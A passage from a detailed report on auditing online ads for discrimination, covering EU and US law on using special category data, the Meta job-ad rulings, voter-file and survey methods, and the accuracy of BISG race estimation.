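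Finally, condition (f) requires the company to record why it needed special category data and why other data would not have worked. Many of the fairness teams that Andrus and colleagues interviewed had trouble getting approval from their legal departments. These teams now must show that they meet a definite but demanding list of conditions.

### What the data-protection authorities changed

The European Commission's original proposal was looser. Two bodies examined it in January 2026: the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data-protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), they supported a wider exception in principle, accepting that no list of high-risk systems could be complete and that undetected bias might harm more people than the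 testing would. But they objected to the wording, which they thought companies could abuse.

| What the authorities asked for | What the final text does |
|---|---|
| Require "strict" necessity of everyone, where the proposal had only "necessary" or "necessary and proportionate" | Requires strict necessity in both paragraphs |
| Outside high-risk systems, allow the processing only where the risk from bias is serious enough to justify it | Lists the kinds of harm that qualify, but sets no separate test of seriousness |
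| Give examples of systems that are not high-risk but would justify the processing | Gives one example, in a recital: tools that assess applications for public permits or licences |
| Make clear whether companies outside the high-risk class have a duty to test | States that they have none under Article 4a |

The authorities therefore got what they wanted on strict necessity and part of what they wanted on the rest. An auditor of housing ads can cite unlawful discrimination, one of the listed harms, but has no official advertising example to rely on.

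The EDPB and EDPS also insisted that data-protection authorities should be the first to supervise this kind of processing. DLA Piper notes that the European Commission's AI Office will enforce the AI Act for AI systems built into very large online platforms. A platform such as Facebook could have to satisfy both sets of regulators.

### Whether an outside auditor may see the data

Condition (d) requires that the data "are not transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties". On a plain reading, a platform that relies on Article 4a cannot give a university or a consultancy a file of users with their estimated ethnic origins, even under a strict contract. This would rule out Veale and Binns's trusted third party when the labels come from the platform.

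There are reasons to read the condition less strictly. The GDPR distinguishes third parties from processors, which are contractors that handle data on a company's behalf and follow its instructions. If "other parties" included processors, a company could not even store the labels on rented servers. If it excludes them, an auditor hired as a processor might be allowed to access the labels. But the legislators did not use the GDPR's defined term "third party", and an auditor who takes instructions from the platform is not very independent.

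Other parts of the AI Act are also hard to reconcile with an absolute ban. The Act gives market surveillance authorities full access to the data sets used to develop high-risk systems, so condition (d) presumably does not exclude regulators. One of the original recitals accepts that providers may use outside firms to verify how they manage their data, but it does not mention special category data, so it only weakly supports giving such a firm the labels.

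Secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their data, raises a different problem. The platform could hold the viewing records and a statistics office the labels. They would exchange only coded fragments, each of which looks like random numbers by itself. They could reasonably argue that neither has "accessed" the other's data, but condition (d) also forbids transmission, and the fragments are sent between them.

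A Court of Justice judgment of September 2025 helps the argument for split computation. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular collapsed, an EU agency sent comments from shareholders and creditors to the accountancy firm Deloitte, with codes in place of names. The court held that coded data are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the people. By the same reasoning, a fragment that its recipient cannot decode might not be special category data for that recipient. But the judgment did not concern Article 4a, and the data remain personal for whoever can decode them.

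No official source appears to have interpreted condition (d) on either question. The recital on Article 4a does not explain the condition, and the joint opinion did not discuss it. The EDPB and EDPS announced guidelines, to be written with the Commission, on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together. Those guidelines would be the natural place for an answer.

Until one arrives, the most cautious design leaves the labels where they are. The auditor writes the analysis code, and the platform runs it under supervision and releases only group totals. This should satisfy even a strict reading, provided the totals are large enough to hide individuals, but the auditor has to trust the platform's records. Alternatively, researchers can avoid Article 4a by recruiting volunteers and obtaining their explicit consent. Consent is a different exception, so condition (d) does not apply.

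### The ban on ads based on sensitive profiles

Article 26 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, forbids platforms to show people ads based on profiling that uses special category data. Profiling means automated processing that evaluates a person, for instance by predicting their interests.

Article 26 of the Digital Services Act bars platforms from using ethnic origin to choose which ads to show people. It does not forbid an auditor from estimating ethnic origin afterwards to count how many people in each group saw a housing ad, because the auditor is not showing anybody an ad. It does not authorise the count either, so the platform still needs an exception under the GDPR.

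The ban does not remove the need to count ad recipients by group. A European platform that deletes every ethnic category from its ad system could still skew delivery by ethnic origin, as Facebook's Special Ad Audiences did by sex and age.

Correcting the skew is legally riskier than measuring it. If users of Moroccan background see too few ads for flats, and the platform responds by raising the ads' scores for users it estimates to belong to that group, ethnic origin helps to decide who sees an ad. Article 26 appears to forbid this, whatever the motive. Article 4a permits the use of special category data to correct bias, but it is an exception to the GDPR's ban, not to the one in Article 26. It would be safer to use the labels only to find out which input causes the skew, then change the system for everybody and measure again.

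The Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms to assess every year whether their services endanger fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, taking their advertising systems into account. This gives them a reason to measure discrimination, but the Act does not require them to use ethnic data to do so. Separate provisions give approved researchers access to some platform data.

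### The Dutch and French decisions on Meta's job ads

Article 4a may create no duty to test, but equality law can create one. The Dutch and French decisions against Meta concerned sex discrimination, so the complainants did not need special category data.

Both cases grew out of Global Witness's test ads. Dotto reports that the organisation ran the ads in six countries and that the results led to four complaints by Bureau Clara Wichmann and its French counterpart, the Fondation des Femmes. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that, in the combined results, men made up 90.9% of the audience for jobs stereotypically held by men, such as mechanic, and women made up 78.6% of the audience for jobs such as preschool teacher.

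The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights treated showing job ads to Facebook users as a service under Dutch equal treatment law, so Meta, as well as the employers, had to avoid discrimination. This account comes from Prakken d'Oliveira, the complainants' law firm. The institute accepted the test as grounds for presuming indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. Meta then had to rebut that presumption.

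Meta did not succeed. According to MediaLaws, the company acknowledged that gender could be one of the algorithm's inputs and did not refute the suggestion that this could promote stereotyping. Bannor told Anadolu Ajansı that at the hearing Meta had also named age, interests and location as inputs. Meta argued throughout the case that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

The institute went beyond the individual ads and held that Meta has a duty of care to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping, investigate how much occurs and take measures against it. Meta had not shown that it did so, and this counted against it. By contrast, some of the lawyers in the interviews by Andrus and colleagues feared that testing would produce evidence against their own companies.

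On 10 October 2025, the French watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, ruled that Facebook's system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender" (translation from HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*). It recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France take measures to make job ads non-discriminatory, according to Reuters. The company had three months to do so, according to Anadolu Ajansı.

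Neither body can force Meta to comply. The Dutch institute issues opinions rather than judgments. The French Défenseur des droits explains in its *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026) that its decisions are not binding, but that it can follow an ignored recommendation with a formal order and a deadline. If the recipient ignores that too, the Défenseur can publish a special report naming the recipient. A court could still take a different view of Meta's duties.

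The Dutch institute's reasoning could extend to ethnic origin and religion, which Dutch equal treatment law also protects. Monitoring for discrimination on those grounds would require special category data. Meta would then have a duty of care under equality law and a conditional permission under Article 4a, and nobody has yet tested how well the two work together. Outsiders would also find it harder to establish a presumption of discrimination, because Facebook's report on who saw an ad does not include ethnic origin.

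### American limits on collecting race

The United States has no general federal privacy law comparable to the GDPR. Its civil-rights laws mostly restrict what companies do to people because of their race, and leave companies free to record people's race.

The Fair Housing Act of 1968, for example, forbids discrimination in selling, renting and financing homes on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status or national origin. It also forbids housing ads that indicate a preference based on any of these characteristics. The Act does not stop a platform from estimating its users' race to check who sees the ads, which Meta did after its 2022 settlement with the Justice Department.

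In 2015 the Supreme Court confirmed that people can sue under the Act over disparate impact, roughly the American equivalent of indirect discrimination, without proving that anyone intended to discriminate. But a statistical gap alone is not enough, and they must show that a particular policy caused it. The paired-ads test can rule out some other causes, so it is valuable to lawyers as well as researchers.

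Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, lenders generally may not ask applicants about their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The idea was that a loan officer who did not know an applicant's race could not hold it against them. For home mortgages, however, lenders must request and report this information so that the authorities can look for discrimination. A bank that wants to check its car loans for discrimination has no such records and has to estimate race instead.

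Regulation B lets lenders collect otherwise forbidden information for a self-test, a study that a lender designs specifically to check its own compliance. For example, a bank could send Black and white testers to ask about the same loan and compare how its staff treat them. The results of a self-test are privileged, so regulators and applicants generally cannot obtain them or use them against the lender.

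A lender keeps the privilege only if it takes appropriate corrective action when the test shows that a violation probably occurred. It loses the privilege if it discloses the results or uses them in its own defence. The test must also produce information that the lender's loan files do not already contain, so a new statistical analysis of old applications does not qualify.

Platforms get little from Regulation B's self-test exception because the regulation applies to lenders, and a platform that shows a bank's ad is usually not one. The Fair Housing Act has a similar privilege, but it covers only tests of mortgage lending. If Meta measured the skew in its own housing ads, the results would probably have no special protection in a lawsuit. Lawyers in the United States therefore have reason to worry that an audit could create evidence against the platform.

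### State privacy laws

About twenty US states have passed general privacy laws. Most require a company to obtain consent before it processes sensitive data, which usually includes race, religion and health but, as in the EU, not sex or age. California does not require consent beforehand, but it lets people tell a company to limit its use of their sensitive information.

Colorado's rules also cover "sensitive data inferences", which would probably include an estimate, based on a person's name and address, of the probability that they are Black. A company may make some inferences about adults without consent, but it must delete them within 24 hours and may not share them, even with its own contractors. This sharing rule is stricter than the more generous readings of condition (d).

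Maryland's law, in effect since October 2025, forbids companies to use personal data in ways that unlawfully deny people equal access to goods or services, but explicitly exempts a company's own testing to prevent or reduce unlawful discrimination. Another provision forbids collecting or using sensitive data unless this is strictly necessary to provide something the consumer has asked for. Since few consumers ask for an audit of housing ads, this provision may bar a company from collecting or using sensitive data for one. The testing exemption belongs to the first rule, so a company cannot safely assume that it also overrides the second.

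A national platform faces different rules for users in Maryland, Colorado and California. It could follow the strictest rules everywhere or leave some states out of its audit, though leaving them out would make the results less representative.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

For decades, the threat of a federal disparate-impact case gave companies a reason to look for unintended discrimination. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to stop prioritising such cases, with the aim of eliminating disparate-impact liability as far as possible.

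The agencies responsible for jobs, housing and credit then moved away from disparate impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact by the end of September 2025. That month, the Department of Housing and Urban Development withdrew its 2024 guidance on digital advertising, which had explained how ad delivery could violate the Fair Housing Act. In January 2026, it proposed deleting its disparate-impact regulation and leaving disparate-impact questions to the courts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B in November 2025.

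An executive order cannot repeal a statute or overturn a Supreme Court decision. Congress wrote disparate impact into federal employment law in 1991, and the Court's 2015 ruling allowing disparate-impact claims in housing still stands. Private plaintiffs can bring these claims under the employment and housing laws, and a later administration could resume enforcement. The legal basis for such claims in credit is weaker, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not mention disparate impact and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers it.

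Meta's settlement with the Justice Department required it to measure and reduce skew in housing ads, but was due to run only until June 2026. For most platforms, the strongest reasons to test for skew now come from the states and private lawsuits.

Some states have moved in the opposite direction from the federal government. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI in recruitment in ways that have a discriminatory effect, regardless of intent. New Jersey adopted detailed rules on disparate impact in December 2025. California's employment regulations, which took effect in October 2025, specifically cover automated systems that direct job ads to particular groups. Evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant in a lawsuit, which gives an employer a reason to ask a platform whether it has tested its ad delivery. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice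 Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, but the order does not itself cancel any of them.

Courts have also allowed claims against platforms. In 2023 a California appeals court revived a lawsuit by a woman who alleged that Facebook had kept insurance ads from her because of her age and sex. The court held that Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what others post, did not protect Facebook's own ad tools.

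The Equal Rights Center, a civil-rights group in Washington, sued Meta in February 2025, alleging that the company steers for-profit colleges' ads towards Black users. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann had found the same pattern in their 2024 audit. The group sued under District of Columbia law, which also forbids practices with a discriminatory effect. A judge has allowed the case to proceed.

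## Using labels people gave themselves: self-identification, surveys and voter files

An auditor who may lawfully use group labels still has to get them. For race, the obvious source is people's own answers, so the auditor doesn't have to guess from a name or photograph. Some platforms ask their members, some researchers run surveys or recruit volunteers, and a few US states record race in their public voter registration lists.

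| | Self-identification on a platform | Survey or volunteer panel | Public voter file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The person's own answer, within the platform's categories | The person's own answer, within the survey's categories | The person's own answer, possibly many years old |
| Consent | Given to the platform, though not always for audits | Given for the study | None for audits |
| Coverage | Few members, who choose themselves | Small, though researchers can choose whom to invite | Most registered voters, but in few states |
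| Privacy cost | The platform keeps a record of race tied to an account | Depends on who holds the answers | Auditors send voters' names and addresses to the platform |

### Asking a platform's members

LinkedIn asks its US members to state their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey called Self-ID. About 6% have done so, according to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the company tests its own systems. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024) reports the same figure.

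At that rate, a job ad with 1,000 viewers would have about 60 whose race is known. If one in eight of those were Black, the auditor would be judging the ad's delivery to Black users from seven or eight people. Pooling many ads would enlarge the sample, but it would not correct for any differences between the people who answered and those who did not.

LinkedIn tried to correct for non-response with propensity scores. The analyst uses what the company knows about all members to estimate how likely each was to answer, then gives more weight to respondents who resemble those who did not. Osoba and colleagues report that the corrected results showed the right direction of bias but did not reliably measure its size. The company would also have had to rebuild the correction for every system it tested. It considered guessing members' race from the affiliations they had expressed, but rejected this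 because affiliations are unreliable evidence and it did not want to assign anyone a race. It now uses the Self-ID answers only to supplement estimates from BISG, which are based on surnames and addresses.

Badrinarayanan and colleagues explain that members can opt out of having their data used in these tests. An opt-out is weaker than the explicit consent a European platform would need if it relied on consent to use the same answers.

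### Surveys and volunteer panels

A survey lets the researcher decide whom to ask. In 2022 Instagram began inviting randomly selected US users to state their race or ethnicity. The survey company YouGov hosted the questionnaire, which Meta describes as a single voluntary question, asked outside the platform and protected by encryption. Random invitations prevent the bias that would arise if keen users could volunteer, but anyone invited can still ignore the question.

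Members of volunteer panels tell researchers their race and let them record the ads they see, so the auditor does not depend on the platform's report. But if an ad reaches one user in a thousand, only about two people in a panel of 2,000 will see it. A panel can therefore show broad patterns across thousands of ads but can rarely test one employer's campaign. In their 2025 work on inferred attributes, Imana and colleagues note that auditors have tried volunteers but mostly use voter files, which are cheaper and easier to get.

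People's willingness to take part depends on who asks and why. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* surveyed 833 job seekers in Europe about sharing sensitive data to check hiring software for bias. They trusted research centres more than commercial companies. When asked directly what mattered, they stressed the type of information collected and the privacy protection, but the fairness goal and the payment mattered more when they chose between hypothetical schemes. They were also more willing to join schemes that asked for more data, perhaps because those seemed more likely to achieve something. Because the schemes were hypothetical, the results are weak evidence of how many people would actually hand over their data.

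The study also raises a problem with consent. A job seeker may feel unable to refuse an employer's request, in which case the consent is not freely given. A university making the same request has less power over the person's future.

### How missing answers distort a measured gap

US mortgage lenders have long had to deal with missing race data because applicants may refuse to state their race. If someone declines in person, the lender must record a guess based on appearance or surname, according to the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator. If someone declines online, by post or by phone, the lender records only that the information is missing.

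By 2022, 23% of listed loans had no race or ethnicity data, according to *NCRC Raises Concerns About Missing Demographic Data in HMDA* (Manas, 2022). NCRC, the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, is an American group that campaigns for fair lending. The share of home-purchase loans going to Black and Hispanic borrowers had risen slightly since 2020, but NCRC could not tell whether the gain was real or caused by the worsening data.

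Fortune (2024) reports that analysts had long assumed applicants who declined to give their race were more likely to be white. The NCRC left loans without racial data out of its calculations. This gives correct racial shares only if the excluded borrowers have the same racial mix as the rest, which is unknown. Meehan and Park (2025), in *Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Application Process*, analysed over 37 million applications and treated "race not provided" as a separate group. This keeps those applicants in the analysis but cannot show whether Black applicants among them fared worse.

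The same problem can hide skew in an ad audit. Suppose 10,000 Black users and 10,000 white users could have seen a job ad, and it reached 20% of the Black users and 30% of the white users, a true gap of 10 percentage points. The platform then surveys everyone about their race. Among white users, 10% answer whether or not they saw the ad. Among Black users, the most active see more ads and answer more surveys, so 12% of those who saw the ad answer, compared with 7% of those who did not.

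| | Saw the ad and answered | Did not see it and answered | Measured reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black users | 2,000 × 12% = 240 | 8,000 × 7% = 560 | 240 / 800 = 30% |
| White users | 3,000 × 10% = 300 | 7,000 × 10% = 700 | 300 / 1,000 = 30% |

The gap has disappeared, and a survey ten times larger with the same response rates would miss it too.

A low response rate in one group biases the results less if it is unrelated to whether people saw the ad. If 5% of all Black users answered, 100 of 500 respondents would have seen the ad, which is the correct 20%. But Black users would make up only 100 of the 400 respondents who saw the ad, or 25%, when their true share of the audience was 40%. An auditor who compared that 25% with a true eligible share of 50% would report a gap of 25 points instead of 10. Calculating the eligible share from the same respondents gives 33%, and a gap of about 8 points,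 which is much closer to the true gap.

Auditors can test how much missing labels matter by filling them in under different assumptions. For Google users whose sex was unknown, Corpus and Koenecke assumed in turn that they were equally likely to be male or female, that they resembled the labelled users, and that 58% were male, a figure from a marketing company. Under most of these assumptions, their attempt to even out one campaign's delivery still brought it closer to equal than the original. This test works well when most people have labels, but when only 6% do, the result depends almost entirely on the assumptions.

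### How outside auditors use voter files

Voter files avoid much of this problem because people supply their race when they register, long before any audit. But only nine states asked for race or ethnicity on the registration form as of August 2025, while 28 asked for sex or gender, according to Ballotpedia's *Voter registration forms by state*. Campaign Legal Center's older article *Asking Voters About Race* lists eight states that asked about race: Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Louisiana, North Carolina, Pennsylvania, South Carolina and Tennessee. States that collect the answers don't necessarily release them. Ballotpedia mentions California using racial data for voter outreach, but *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026) found no self-reported race in the state's voter files and had to estimate it.

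Since Meta reports where an ad's viewers are but not their race, auditors build an audience in which location reveals race. For their 2024 audit of college ads, Imana and colleagues used North Carolina's file and the regions in Meta's reports, which were television markets defined by the ratings company Nielsen. The method works as follows:

1. Divide the regions into two groups. One contained Raleigh-Durham, Wilmington and two others, and the second contained Charlotte, Greensboro and Greenville-New Bern.
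2. Pick 15,000 Black voters at random from the first group of regions and 15,000 white voters from the second.
3. Upload their details to Meta as a Custom Audience, a tool that lets an advertiser show ads to a list of named people. Meta matches the list to its users' accounts.
4. Run the ads, then read Meta's count of people reached in each region. Count everyone in the first group of regions as Black and everyone in the second as white, and discard anyone reached elsewhere.

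One of Meta's reports, for example, shows 712 people reached in Raleigh-Durham and 562 in Charlotte. If the audience contained only Black voters from Raleigh-Durham and white voters from Charlotte, 56% of these 1,274 people would be Black. The method misclassifies some people, since a Black voter from Raleigh who sees the ad while visiting Charlotte counts as white.

A larger worry is that the two regions may differ in ways unrelated to race. The paired-ads test removes differences that affect both ads equally, such as heavier Facebook use in Raleigh, but not a regional preference for one of the ads. If Raleigh residents of every race preferred the for-profit college, its ad would go disproportionately to Raleigh, and the auditor would read this as skew towards Black users.

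To check whether region or race causes the skew, auditors repeat the test with a "flipped" audience, taking white voters from the first group of regions and Black voters from the second. If the cause is region, the for-profit ad will still go to Raleigh, but the apparent skew will now be towards white users. If the cause is race, the skew will still be towards Black users. The college audit tested three pairs of colleges both ways, making six tests, and the skew was towards Black users in all six.

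Region can have a large effect on the raw percentages. When Imana and colleagues used whole states instead, with Black voters from Florida and white voters from North Carolina, about 52% of the people who saw one for-profit college's ad were Black. When they swapped the states, the figure was 70%. They suspected that people in the two states use the platform differently. An auditor who ran only one version and looked at only one ad could have been misled.

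The flip doubles the cost, so auditors sometimes skip it. Imana, Shen and colleagues skipped it in their 2025 study of the system Meta built to correct skew, because earlier flips within North Carolina had given similar results. Skipping it is reasonable in a study that runs the same ad with and without the correction, but risky in a new state or with new regions.

Auditors now have to use new regions because Meta removed Nielsen's regions from all its targeting and reporting on 22 June 2026 and replaced them with Comscore Markets, as Opoosun (2026) announced in *Transitioning to Comscore Markets for automotive model ads*. NinjaCat's *Meta Ads* (2026), a notice from a company that makes advertising reports, confirms that the old breakdown returns no data and that advertisers can get one by Comscore Market instead. Auditors can assign voters to the new regions, but they should repeat the flip.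 The method depends on a report that Meta provides for other reasons and can change at any time.

### Equal uploads, unequal audiences

Only voters whose details match an account can see the ad, and many do not match. On LinkedIn, about 12% of the names auditors uploaded from North Carolina's voter file matched an account. Facebook does not publish its match rates, but it gives advertisers the approximate size of each matched audience.

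Imana, Shen and colleagues uploaded lists of 30,000 people with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. To estimate the makeup of the matched audience, they uploaded each group separately and took the midpoint of the size range that Meta reported. The matched audience was about 43% Black and 57% white, and 45% male and 55% female. Black voters therefore matched at about three-quarters of the rate of white voters (0.43 / 0.57 = 0.75).

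This matters because delivery variance compares the people who saw an ad with those who could have seen it. Voters without a matched account could not have seen it, so the correct baseline is the matched audience, which is close to 43% Black, rather than the uploaded list, which is 50% Black. If 53% of an ad's impressions go to Black users, its delivery variance is 0.10 measured from the matched audience but only 0.03 measured from the uploaded list. If 43% go to Black users, the uploaded list gives a variance of 0.07 when the true figure is about zero.

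The matched shares only approximate Meta's baseline, which gives more weight to people who see more ads. But they are within a percentage point of the researchers' separate estimate of that hidden baseline. For that estimate, the researchers averaged delivery across the ads that ran with Meta's correction switched on. The average was 42% to Black users and 58% to white users. Using it as the baseline assumes that the correction works, but the matched shares do not depend on that assumption.

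An auditor who wants a balanced audience can upload more voters from the group with the lower match rate. At these match rates, a list of 17,100 Black and 12,900 white voters should produce roughly equal numbers of matched accounts. The paired-ads test does not need this adjustment because both ads target the same matched audience, but its results still apply only to the voters Meta could match.

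### The privacy cost of voter files

Imana and colleagues consider the added privacy risk minimal. The voter lists were already public, the researchers never learned who saw the ads, and they published only totals. Ethics boards at two universities approved the work. The researchers add that using such lists may need further thought where the GDPR applies.

This defence is fair but incomplete, because the voters gave their race in order to register, and nobody asked them whether a researcher could send their names and addresses to Meta. Even if the upload has no column for race, anyone who holds the list can work out each person's race from their address once the auditor publishes which regions supplied Black voters. Uploading each group separately, as the check on match rates requires, makes this even easier. Auditors can reduce the risk by giving the lists neutral names and deleting them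 from the platform after the test.

Most states also prohibit commercial use of voter files, according to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission, so a consultancy that audits for a fee may not be able to copy a university's method. The files have also become politically contested. By March 2026 the Justice Department had sued 29 states and the District of Columbia for not handing over their voter lists, according to USAFacts' *Voter lists*. Campaign Legal Center, a voting-rights group, asks whether officials could use the racial data in such files to suppress minority votes, and notes that most of the states that collect it have a documented history of doing so.

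### Auditing without a voter file

In most countries and most US states, an outside auditor has no public list that gives people's race. The auditor could instead recruit volunteers who state their ethnic origin and explicitly agree to let the auditor upload their contact details. The regional method would then work exactly as in North Carolina, with volunteers of each origin drawn from different regions. Recruiting enough volunteers would be expensive, because many would not match an account and only some of the rest would see the ad. The volunteers would also differ from people who refused, though both ads in a paired test would target the same volunteers.

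Auditors can also classify areas instead of people. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), an experiment on social media comments, used Facebook audiences built from ZIP codes grouped by racial composition and voting record. An auditor could do the same with districts whose ethnic make-up appears in official statistics, but the differences between groups will look smaller than they are. Suppose an ad reaches 20% of minority users and 30% of everyone else, a gap of 10 points. It would reach 23% of users in a district where 70% belong to the minority and 29% in one where 10% do, a gap of 6 points.

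The auditor can divide the 6 points by the difference in composition, 0.6, to recover the original 10 points. This is a simple form of ecological inference, which uses totals for areas to estimate how individuals behave. It works only if the ad reaches minority users at the same rate in both districts, and reaches everyone else at the same rate in both. Differences in wealth or phone coverage between the districts could break that assumption. In the United States, Facebook's 2019 limits on ZIP code targeting also rule out this design for housing, job and credit ads.

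## Inferring race from names and addresses

When people have not stated their race and no voter file records it, an auditor can estimate it from their surname and the racial make-up of their district. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which Marc Elliott and colleagues published in 2009 to measure inequality in American health care. Regulators have since used it to examine lenders, and LinkedIn and Meta use it to check their own systems.

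### Combining a surname with an address

BISG needs two tables from the US census. One lists surnames, with the percentage of people bearing each surname who are white, Black, Hispanic and so on. The other counts the residents of each small area by race, which shows what fraction of all Black Americans, for example, live there. *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (2022) gives the calculation:

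P(race given surname and area) = P(race given surname) × P(area given race) ÷ total

The total is the sum of the same product over all the racial groups, so the probabilities add up to 1.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule. A group's probability is proportional to its share of the population multiplied by the chance that one of its members has both this surname and this address:

P(race given surname and area) ∝ P(race) × P(surname and area given race)

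If surname and area are independent within each race, the last term splits into P(surname given race) × P(area given race). P(race) × P(surname given race) is proportional to P(race given surname), again by Bayes' rule. This leaves P(race given surname) and P(area given race), the two factors in the formula.

In a hypothetical example, 50% of people with a particular surname are white, 40% are Black and 10% are of other races. One of them lives in an area that is home to four times as large a fraction of all Black Americans as of all white Americans or all Americans of other races.

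| | White | Black | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability from the surname | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Relative likelihood of the area | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Product | 0.50 | 1.60 | 0.10 |
| Product ÷ 2.20 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.05 |

The surname alone suggests a white person, but adding the address raises the probability of being Black to about 0.73. This can happen even where white residents outnumber Black residents, because there are so many more white Americans than Black Americans nationally. An auditor who multiplied the surname percentages by the area's own racial percentages would count the national racial mix twice.

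The independence assumption, that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, is not quite true. Vietnamese and Indian Americans both count as Asian, but people called Nguyen are more likely than people called Patel to live in a Vietnamese neighbourhood. *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) addresses the problem by adding data from voter files on which surnames occur where.

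According to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024), the census, which BISG relies on, often undercounts minority groups, and its surname files omit many minority surnames because they are rare. BISG also requires each person's surname and home address. Corpus and Koenecke point out that government advertisers may lack these and have to rely on the platform's own labels.

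### One label or several probabilities

An auditor can turn the probabilities into labels by setting a threshold. At 50%, the auditor counts the person in the example as one Black user. At 80%, no group's probability is high enough, so the auditor drops that person from the analysis.

The auditor can instead keep the probabilities and use them as weights. The person counts as 0.73 of a Black user, 0.23 of a white user and 0.05 of a user of another race. To estimate an ad's reach among Black users, the auditor adds up the probabilities of being Black for everyone who saw the ad and divides by the same sum for everyone who could have seen it.

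If 100 people each have a 73% probability of being Black, a 50% threshold counts all 100 as Black, while weighting by probability counts 73. If the probabilities are accurate, 73 is correct. But a correct count does not guarantee a correct estimate of the gap in ad delivery, because the Black people among the 100 may see different ads from their white neighbours.

### How often the labels are wrong

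*STRATA* (2025) reports an overall error rate of 15.1% for BISG on Florida's voter file. The error rate for one group can be much higher than the overall rate. In their work on inferred attributes, Imana and colleagues applied BISG to 100,000 North Carolina voters with a threshold of 50%. Of the people it labelled Black, 50.3% were not Black, and most of these were white. Of those it labelled white, 17.6% were not white.

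The error is larger for Black voters partly because they are a minority. For example, a group might have 2,000 Black voters and 8,000 white voters. If BISG correctly labels 1,000 of the Black voters and wrongly labels 1,000 of the white voters as Black, half of the people labelled Black are white. Yet only one white voter in eight has the wrong label, and 80% of all labels are correct.

Raising the threshold reduces these errors. With a 70% threshold, the proportion of white people among those labelled Black in North Carolina fell from 47% to 38%. But a high threshold removes everyone whose name and address are ambiguous. This makes it harder to assemble a large audience and leaves out many Black people with common surnames in mixed neighbourhoods.

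The errors are also systematic. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) confirms Lisa Argyle and Michael Barber's finding that BISG tends to label minorities in wealthier, better-educated areas as white. Black surnames overlap most with white ones, so BISG relies most on the address when classifying Black people. Language models, which do not have to start from an area's racial make-up, nearly halved the link between neighbourhood and error for Black voters in three southern states.

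Marriage causes another error, because a Black woman who takes a white husband's surname will look white in the surname table. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) shows that the bias is the product of three quantities: how common such surnames are, how much they lower the estimated probability of a woman's actual race, and how much these women's outcomes differ from those of other women of their race.

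For example, if 10% of Black women have such surnames, and an ad reaches 30% of them and 20% of other Black women, its true reach among Black women is 21%. If BISG gives the first group an average probability of 0.2 of being Black and the second 0.7, the weighted estimate is 20.3%. The error is small here, and becomes large only if the share of Black women with such surnames, the gap in reach and the gap in probability are all large.

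### When a real gap looks too small

Wrong labels mix the groups together. Suppose that 80% of the people labelled Black are Black, 10% of those labelled white are also Black, and everyone else is white. Let b and w be the percentages of Black and white users who saw a job ad. If the errors are unrelated to delivery within each group, a wrongly labelled Black user is as likely to see the ad as a correctly labelled one, and so

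Reach among those labelled Black = 0.8b + 0.2w

Reach among those labelled white = 0.1b + 0.9w

Measured gap = 0.7 × (b − w)

If 20% of the users labelled Black are white and 10% of those labelled white are Black, an ad that reached 20% of Black users and 30% of white users would appear to have reached 22% and 29%. The measured gap would be 7 percentage points instead of 10, a shrinkage called dilution. An auditor who knows the error rates can divide the measured gap by 0.7 to recover the true one, but detecting a diluted gap takes more viewers.

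The multiplier is the Black share of people labelled Black minus the Black share of people labelled white. With the North Carolina error rates, it is about 0.35, so a 10-point gap would appear as 3.5 points. *ℓBISG* (2026) proves a similar result for labels within a single area. If the outcome is unrelated to people's names once race and area are known, even the best possible labels shrink the gap in proportion to the error rate.

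### When a gap looks too large

The dilution formula fails if people with wrong labels differ from others of their race in how often they see the ad. BISG relies on addresses, which reflect income, and income affects many outcomes, so gaps can look larger than they are.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains why BISG overstated discrimination by lenders, as critics had complained. Regulators had used the method to support a $98 million penalty against a car-loan company. In the paper's hypothetical example, there are two groups of 100 loan applicants, A and B, and group membership is estimated from neighbourhood alone. A rich neighbourhood contains 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, while a poor one contains 30 and 70. The lender approves everybody in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so it approves 70% of group A and 30% of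 group B, a gap of 40 points.

With a 50% threshold, the auditor labels everyone in the rich neighbourhood as group A and everyone in the poor one as group B. The measured gap is then 100 points, because the auditor is comparing neighbourhoods instead of groups. Weighting each person by their probability of belonging to each group gives the correct gap of 40 points.

In the second case, the lender approves group B more often than group A in both neighbourhoods, with rates of 80% against 70% in the rich one and 30% against 20% in the poor one. The third case reverses these rates, so that group B is approved less often than group A in each neighbourhood.

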